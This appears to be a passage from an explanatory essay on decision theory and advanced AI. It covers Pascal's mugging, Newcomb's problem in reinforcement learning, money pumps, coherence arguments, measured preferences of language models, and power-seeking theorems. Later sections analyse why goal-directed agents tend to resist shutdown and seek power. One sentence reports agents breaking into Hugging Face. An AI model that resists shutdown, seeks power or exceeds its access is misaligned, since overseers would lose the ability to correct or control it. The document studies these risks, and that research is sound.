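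Much of RL does not meet the assumption of unbounded utility. The cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.9 can collect at most 10 units of discounted reward, so a mugger could not credibly promise it more. It would give up 5 units only if it thought the promise was more than 50% likely to come true.

### What a bound costs

De Blanc suggested that the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function. Suppose Pascal's utility could never exceed a million units. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best offer is worth one ten-billionth of a unit, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

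Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what this remedy gives up. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

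- It is reckless: it ranks a tiny chance of some vast but finite benefit above any certain benefit, however small the chance.
- It is timid: in some cases, no increase in a benefit can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is non-transitive: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

An expected utility maximiser is timid if its utility has an upper bound and reckless otherwise. Suppose that n years have a utility of n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent accepts the first five trades, which give it a ticket for 100,000 years with an expected utility of about 0.994016. The sixth ticket works with probability 0.999⁶, so its expected utility is below 0.994015 however many years the devil writes on it. The agent will therefore refuse any finite number of extra years to avoid reducing its chance of getting them by another 0.1%.

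Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has stranger consequences. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Whenever it would have worked, an improved model saves 10,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the other. In the same cases, the next model saves 100,000 and 998 respectively. Whenever the original would have worked, each model nearly always saves ten times as many people as the one before and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the device has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid at this point would rank the original at least as high as the final model, so it must either reject one of the improvements along the way or give up transitivity.

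A bound can also make the value of an action depend on events far away. If utility counts everything good in the universe, and the good things in remote galaxies have already brought it close to its limit, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost no utility. An agent also needs a lower bound if it is to resist threats as well as promises. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because another year of bad life does not seem less bad after many others.

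Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, as *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes. But the answer can then depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is above any sensible threshold, while the probability of each exact way those years could go might fall below it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by using the most extreme outcomes only to break ties, and find that the repaired rule is timid.

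*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by their paper, argues that people can stop using formal decision theory when it gives bad results, since they managed without it for most of history. Designers could let a machine do the same, but they would have to specify when it should stop calculating and what it should do instead.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose departing from the standard rule in a different way, by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's other tasks. No amount of success at those tasks could then compensate for disobeying. But if the agent still weighs outcomes by probability, it would give up everything it could achieve at those tasks for the slightest reduction in its chance of disobeying, so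 designers would have to prevent that too.

### Newcomb's problem

The formula for expected utility uses P(o | A), the probability of outcome o given act A. Philosophers disagree about what "given" should mean, and the two main answers lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Beforehand, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

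An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction gets these expected values:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

This is evidential decision theory, and it favours taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause, and the choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it is there, taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so a causal decision maker takes both.

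The evidential calculation favors taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal theorists accept that people who take one box usually leave richer. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's blog post, still calls those people irrational, because each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. The dispute has lasted more than half a century. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still describes evidential and causal decision theory as particularly influential, and says that writers often leave key concepts in their models vague or undefined.

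Agents that maximise expected utility are therefore not yet a precise design class. Two such agents with the same goals and equally good information could end up with very different amounts of money. Software is also easier to predict than people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied what reinforcement learning does when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. Their main example is a driverless car. If the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which days those are, careful driving will probably look best. But if other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front, which removes some of the benefit of driving carefully.

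In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x that the agent's policy takes only the opaque box, and it fills that box with probability x. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The table follows from those numbers.

| Probability of taking one box (x) | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward of the policy |
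|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But Bell and colleagues studied value-based agents, which estimate the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. Whatever the probability x that the agent takes one box, taking both brings 5 more. An agent that starts at x = 0.9 will learn this and take both more often, which leads the predictor to fill the opaque box less often. The agent ends up with 5 instead of 10.

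Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. They proved that an agent learning this way can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually almost always chooses the action with the highest estimated value and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that stops exploring can settle on a different policy, because it may never learn that taking both would bring more.

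Some learning agents never settle on a policy when the outcome depends on a prediction of that policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find the agent. The best policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A common type of learner nearly always takes the action it rates highest and otherwise picks at random, so it never mixes the two equally and can't converge. Learners whose action probabilities change more smoothly often do converge, as long as they reduce their randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost certainly never settle. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, against an opponent who copied the agent's probabilities. One type of agent kept switching between moves and stayed with each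 for longer and longer. The researchers believe that even the overall frequency of each move never settles for this agent, but they have not proved it.

Their theorems cover only value-based methods, whereas REINFORCE and PPO, the methods in Turner's essay, are policy-gradient methods. In this example, the REINFORCE formula gives the same result. Each update uses the reward that followed a choice, and at any given x the reward for taking both boxes is higher on average. The update doesn't account for the predictor's response to the new policy.

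The outcome changes if the predictor foresees the choice itself, not just its probability. Taking one box then always brings 10 and taking both always brings 5, so an ordinary learner will take one. Bell and colleagues note that such versions fit the standard model of RL. This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified RL algorithms reached the solution with maximum expected utility. For a language model, the difference can be whether the predictor has the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices as it writes. Someone with both the weights and the seed can run the model beforehand and see exactly what it will write, while someone with only the weights can just estimate the probabilities.

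Designers could also train agents by assigning values to whole policies, which would favour taking one box in either version. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests a new kind of agent on small Newcomb-like problems.

### Taking money from a causal decision maker

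In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision maker misses the large prize but still gains $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which it makes a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average, $0.25 less than the buyer paid.

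A causal decision maker buys a box anyway. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at least one box contains money. At least one of them must therefore have a 50% or better chance of containing money, which gives it an expected value of $1.50 or more. The purchase can't change what the seller did yesterday, so the buyer doesn't count its choice as evidence that the box is empty, although once it has paid, it will agree that the box is probably empty.

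Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays and loses $0.20 for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize. People are often this predictable. By October 2020, one online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly. A coin toss might protect the buyer, but causal decision theory never gives it a positive reason to prefer the coin. A seller who can see the toss could also empty the boxes in response.

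Another defence is that an agent may reasonably judge the same choice differently on Monday and Tuesday. Evidential decision makers also change their minds when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. They would pay in advance to commit themselves to taking one box, but would take both after seeing the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that these agents have learned something in between, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. This defence also doesn't help with the simpler version, which has only one decision.

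Some modified theories do better. An agent that sticks to the plan it would have committed to in advance turns down Monday's offer, but it still buys a box in the one-day version. A more successful modification lets the buyer consider several probability estimates and judge each purchase by the estimate least favorable to it. This buyer would refuse both of the seller's boxes but could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The scheme therefore counts against the standard form of causal decision theory more than against the general idea of judging choices by their effects. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post that makes a related argument, objected that the argument seemed to work only in cases like Death in Damascus, not wherever the two theories disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example closely resembles Death in Damascus, so the same limit may apply to it.

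### Language models as decision makers

Developers don't write either theory into a language model, and training may not favour a single one. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer who judges each action by its expected utility. Such an agent's choices can depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's, and the situation determines which of the two describes its behaviour.

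Researchers can ask models about such problems directly, for example with the multiple-choice questions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Some of these concern attitudes, such as one about exact copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An evidential reasoner cooperates, since its copy will almost certainly do the same, while a causal reasoner defects. Other questions test capability, such as one about whether someone about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem should wear a sleep mask.

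The study measures how similar two models are by counting how often they choose the same answer to the questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. Agreement doesn't show which theory the models follow, or whether they follow one at all. For example, one question listed under attitudes asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both. A causal and an evidential theorist would both say no, so two models may agree on it just because both understood the question.

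A model may also have learned from philosophy papers how each side argues without using either theory when it acts. The devil's tickets could test how it acts, if the devil may offer any number of years for each small cut in probability. An agent whose utility in years of life is unbounded will always trade again if offered enough years, while one whose utility is bounded will eventually refuse any number. A model that stopped in a different place whenever someone reworded the offer would fit neither description, so neither derivation would apply to it. A mugger who found the right wording might still persuade it to hand over money.

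## Whether capable systems must be expected utility maximisers

Some researchers expect that as AI grows more capable, it will become rare for a system's choices to change with the wording of an offer, because inconsistent choices waste money, time and energy. If they are right, theorists can apply expected utility theory to future AI without knowing how anyone will build it.

### Four axioms and a money pump

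The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
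- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options are mixed with the same chance of getting C instead.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can find this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, B has a utility of 0.7.

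The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms, and a designer may have reasons to break one. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, which breaks the continuity axiom because no gamble with any chance of disobeying could be as good as obeying for certain.

The usual defence of the axioms is that a trader can exploit an agent that breaks them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A, then pays $1 to exchange A for C, $1 to exchange C for B, and $1 to exchange B for A. After three trades it has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

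An agent that foresaw all three trades might refuse the first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore uses a version that catches agents who look ahead. The agent is first offered A for $1. If it declines, it is offered B for free, and if it declines that too, it may choose between C and A, also for free. It knows that it would choose C at the end, so at the second offer it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between A for $1 and B for free. It pays for A, which it could have had for free by declining both offers and then choosing A.

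### From wasted money to a forecast

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI able to modify itself would look for its own inconsistencies and repair them, because they leave it worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky argued on Arbital that if a person can easily see how an AI is bound to lose, a strong enough process of optimisation should already have removed the fault. He concluded that sufficiently optimised agents will look coherent to us, although they may still have inconsistencies too subtle for people to find.

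Training can remove inconsistencies even from a system that never examines itself. If developers score a cleaning robot by the state of the floor at the end of the day, a robot that carries the same dirt from room to room will score badly, and training will make that behaviour less likely. But training removes only the inconsistencies that lower the score.

### Utilities over whole histories

The best-known objection comes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. It starts from the observation that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Let h be a complete history of the world, and define

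U(h) = 1 if the creature makes exactly the twitches in h that it would in fact make, and 0 otherwise

The creature always achieves the maximum utility. By the same reasoning, the agent in the money pump can also count as maximising utility, because it may have wanted to hold A, C, B and A in that order and pay $3 for the experience. Grace compares this agent to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted the trip.

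We therefore can't predict what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function, unless we also know what the utility depends on. Carrying dirt in circles is a mistake for a robot whose utility depends only on how clean the floor is and how much charge is left in its battery, but if its utility may depend on anything, no behaviour can be called a mistake. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* both accept this point, although the latter adds that Shah's argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

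Grace looks for that connection inside the agent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the program's actual motives are to get the user a good membership and to save money, and it weighs them differently each time, then it has a reason to change and its makers have a reason to change it. It may also lose out to more consistent competitors.

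She thinks reforming incoherent preferences would usually leave an agent close to where it started. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12, and is unlikely to come to want an elaborate sequence of red and blue balls. It would then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively. So coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely, even if it doesn't rule out any behaviour.

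Grace acknowledges that this reply answers Shah's objection only for systems that already have something like preferences about outcomes, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still fail a test called the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so these choices break independence.

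Another way to give the claim some content is to ask how well simple goals explain what a system does. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compared policies picked at random with policies that are nearly optimal for a randomly chosen reward function. Their score for a policy is

G = P(policy | random reward function) / P(policy | random choice of policy)

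A score of 4 means the policy is four times as likely to arise from optimising a random reward as from picking a policy at random. In environments with 10 states and 4 actions, high-scoring policies tended to reach more states and stay put less often. A twitching creature would score low, even though it maximises some utility function.

Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the idea to Llama-2-7B, a small language model. They fine-tuned some copies on every word-piece of a text and others on only one or ten, and a classifier could distinguish the two groups from the models' internal activity. The classifier can therefore detect a difference in training, but it is much less clear whether that difference has anything to do with pursuing goals.

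### Agents that leave some options unranked

Other critics reject completeness. A household robot might have no preference between cleaning the kitchen and sorting the post. It might also prefer a clean kitchen to one with a streak left on the floor, yet have no preference between the streaky kitchen and the sorted post. This differs from indifference, because a robot that valued the clean kitchen and the sorted post equally would choose the post over the streaky kitchen.

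A trader might try to exploit the gap. The robot is about to clean the kitchen properly, but lets the trader switch it to the post because it has no preference between the two. It then lets the trader switch it from the post to the streaky kitchen for the same reason, and ends up with something worse than it had. But unlike the agent with circular preferences, the robot would have found it just as acceptable to refuse at each step.

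The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that the theorems usually cited here show that preferences obeying the axioms can be represented by a utility function, not that all other agents can be exploited. He also described a rule that protects the robot, which is never to accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the clean kitchen, the robot will refuse the streaky one, and it can do this without ranking the kitchen against the post. Sami Petersen formalised such a rule in the same year.

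Gustafsson had anticipated this kind of defence in his book. He holds that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, so once the clean kitchen is no longer available, it can't be a reason to refuse the streaky one. This is a serious point about rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction of how AI systems will behave. A program can easily keep a list of offers it has refused, and it doesn't need to discard that list to be competent.

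The philosopher Adam Bales points out that an agent must use time and computing power to make all its choices consistent. If traders who exploit its inconsistencies rarely take more than a few dollars from it, the agent may lose more by removing them than by leaving them in place. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on Thornley, Petersen and Bales to argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit any single utility function.

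John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that such gaps tend to close. They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one member of the robot's committee wants clean floors and another wants quiet. Tomorrow the robot will receive one of two equally likely offers. One makes the floors 10 units cleaner and the house 1 unit noisier, and the other makes the house 10 units quieter and the floors 1 unit dirtier. Either offer would meet a veto on the day. But if the members agree today to accept whichever comes, each can expect to gain

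0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units

From then on, the robot acts on these offers as though it had one utility function covering both aims.

The deal leaves many other choices open, because both offers are worth accepting under any utility function that gives cleanliness between 1/11 and 10/11 of the total weight. Closing all the gaps would take many more deals. The members also have to foresee the offers, agree on how likely they are, and be able to bind the robot in advance. A capable planner could probably do all this, unless its designers had taken care to prevent it. Wentworth and Lorell have identified a real pressure towards completeness, but it acts on agents that already look ahead and bargain between their own aims.

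Training may also add to the pressure, though less deliberately. Benavoli and colleagues observe that companies usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers can't be compared. A person forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational in the training data. A reward model trained on such data gives each answer a score, so it ranks them even if the person couldn't.

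### Whether language models rank outcomes consistently

Researchers can at least check how consistent existing models' preferences are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer. The events came from a list of 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and the models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, 10 with the events in each order, to estimate how often a model chose each event.

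They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each event x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability, giving 50% for 0 and about 84% for 1. For example, if the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the result is 1, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict comparisons that weren't used to fit them, the closer the model's answers come to forming a single ranking.

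| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out comparisons predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence in a preference | 90.3% | 58.7% |

The utilities predicted the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The more capable models also valued gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to their expected utility. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when the team translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or put them after long stretches of programming work.

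Mazeika and colleagues also report that preferences went in a circle less than 1% of the time in the largest models. This is hard to reconcile with their figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10 and 20% if it is natural. Either rate is still far from random, but a money pump could exploit the circular preferences that remain.

The results on completeness are weaker. The model can only answer "A" or "B", with no option for events it can't compare, so the experiment treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Averaging over both orders also makes a model look indifferent if it always picks the first option, when it may have no ranking of the two events at all.

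Larger models moved further from the coherent ideal when choosing between payments at different times. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and larger models fitted this curve better than smaller ones did. People tend to discount the future this way too. For example, an agent might value a payment t months away at its amount divided by (1 + 0.2t). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $306 and $294. A year later, if it still discounts the same way, it will want to switch back, and a trader could charge it once for switching to the later payment and again for switching back. The discounted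 sum used in RL avoids this, because each extra month reduces value by the same proportion.

Models' behaviour also matches these rankings only loosely. When the largest models were asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far above lives in others, although it may deny this when asked directly. An agent that maximised one utility function would not change its answer when the same question was put differently.

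### Whether their mistakes are consistent

The forecast of coherence has a rival. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes more of a "hot mess", harder to explain by a single goal. In January 2026 he tested the idea with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

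error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". If the correct answer is 10 and a model always outputs 7, the squared error is 9, all of it from bias, so the share is 0%. If it outputs 7 half the time and 11 the other half, the average is 9, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so the share is 80%.

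They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the split suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. Their findings depend on what one varies:

- Reasoning length: across the tasks and models, the variance share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.
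- Difficulty and size: as Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell on easy questions. On the hardest it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.
- A simple optimisation task: the team trained networks to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, the variance share rises from 50% to 67%. Larger Qwen3 models did make fewer errors overall.

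Long reasoning may also be a sign of difficulty, since models think longer about hard questions. To allow for this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a clearly higher variance share, with almost the same accuracy. But a model may think longer on the attempts in which it happens to become confused. When the team told models to reason for longer, the variance share fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So these results don't show that giving a model more time to think makes it less coherent.

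Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like an agent pursuing a bad goal. Their general reason is that, among all possible systems that change over time, those that optimise a given fixed quantity are vanishingly rare. This is compatible with Shah's observation, because a system may optimise some strange function of its whole history without optimising any particular thing we have in mind. But, as with counts of possible minds, we can infer little from rarity among possible systems about which ones developers will train.

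Their tasks also had clear correct answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They warn that when the objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Average results on exam questions don't rule out failures like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face through a long series of moves that, on METR's account, mainly served one purpose.

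### Stable rankings and unstable work

Mazeika and colleagues studied models' stated preferences, while Hägele and colleagues studied their errors on tasks with a correct answer, so the growth of consistency in the first study doesn't contradict the growth of the variance share in the second. A model could rank all 500 events the same way every time and still break a program differently on each attempt, or it could make the same arithmetic mistake every day and have circular preferences.

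The format of the questions also matters, because a model that answers with one letter has little room to vary its response. When Hägele and colleagues let Sonnet 4 reason before answering a question about being disconnected, its answer differed on nearly every attempt. Neither study gave models a budget and a series of trades, which would test more directly whether they end up worse off by their own standards.

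Combining or comparing attempts from many copies of a model also cancels most of their random errors, but leaves any preference that all the copies share. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias didn't change, so averaging 32 attempts removes about 97% of the variance and none of the bias. They caution that this works poorly for actions in the world, which can't be undone and tried again.

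## Agents with goals: self-preservation and the pursuit of power

More systems count as having goals than as maximising expected utility, because a system can steer towards an outcome without ranking every possible event consistently. The best-known prediction about agents with goals is that they will try to stay switched on and gain power, whatever their final goals are. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that fetches coffee will try to stay switched on even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

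### Two forms of the thesis

Omohundro argued in 2008 that rational agents will tend to protect themselves, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it is still running. Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. He held that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. While Omohundro predicted what agents will do by default, Bostrom started from what would be useful to them and inferred what they will do. Critics have since attacked that inference.

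*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists instrumental goals other than survival that writers have proposed, including gaining resources, information and intelligence, keeping options open, and protecting the agent's own final goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips, for example, has reason to protect that goal, because it expects fewer paperclips if somebody changes it to want fewer. Tarsney thinks many or all of these instrumental goals are forms of power, since each makes the agent better able to achieve its final goals.

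### One way to be off and three ways to stay on

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said how wide the "wide range" of goals is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to measure it within the mathematics of reinforcement learning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Alex Turner, the lead researcher, later argued that training probably doesn't produce agents whose main aim is reward.

Suppose a robot can either press a switch that turns it off for good or walk to one of three rooms and stay there forever. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters. If we draw a reward at random for each of the four end states, in the same way for all four, each is equally likely to get the highest reward. Turning off is therefore best in a quarter of the draws, and staying on is best in the other three quarters. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best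 in 99% of draws. The robot usually stays on because the highest reward is usually in one of the rooms, even though it places no value on being on itself.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting there, to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front, where γ is the discount factor, keeps power finite when the agent looks far ahead. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

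### What "most" means

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards independently. Suppose the off state and the three rooms are worth 9, 5, 3 and 1 in some order, and the robot goes to whichever is worth 9. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers, six put the 9 on the off state, so the robot turns itself off, and 18 put it on a room, so the robot goes there instead. The same is true of any other four different numbers.

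Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour the option with more end states, in the sense that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour that option as favour the one with fewer. The larger set of end states must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, but the two sets don't have to overlap. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best for the player to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

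The theorem about end states is much more useful for predicting where an optimal agent tends to finish than how it gets there. Under most reward functions, an optimal robot would not stay forever on one particular spot in a room, but it may still cross that spot. Shutdown is a special case because the robot can't leave the off state once it enters. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a few very high values can raise it even when most reward functions favor a different path.

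Their proofs assume an agent that acts optimally in an environment with a finite number of states. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in most real tasks can't observe everything relevant, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

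How a theorist divides the world into states matters as much. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Replacing the robot's one off switch with nine sleep modes would make 12 end states, and sleep would be best in three quarters of the draws. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers have an easy remedy. But a sophisticated agent would probably notice that the sleep modes hardly differ and value them alike, and then the number of end states would be little help in predicting what it will do.

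A defender of the theorem could reply that the nine sleep modes change nothing outside the robot, so an agent with goals in the outside world has reason to treat them as one option, while staying on lets it bring about many different outcomes there. This reply is plausible and restores the original count, but it depends on an assumption about what the agent's goals concern, and the counting argument was meant to work without any such assumption.

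### Goals that fit the training

Training limits which goals an AI could have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore considered only the goals that training leaves possible. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the coin game described earlier, for example, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions at random.

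Suppose the agent meets a situation that never came up in training. It can shut down or do something else, and every state it can reach from there is also new. Swapping the rewards of these new states doesn't change how the agent should have behaved in training, so the swapped version is in the set too.

The proof compares the off state with any state in which the agent can stay or to which it can keep returning. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to that state. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, so shutdown can be the best choice only if

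reward for shutdown ≥ V × reward for the other state

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever gets a total discounted reward of 10 times that state's reward per visit. Suppose shutdown gives a single reward of 8, and another state, where the agent can stay forever, gives 0.5 per visit. Staying on is then worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.5 and staying on is worth 80, so the agent stays on. If there are n states where the agent can stay forever, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

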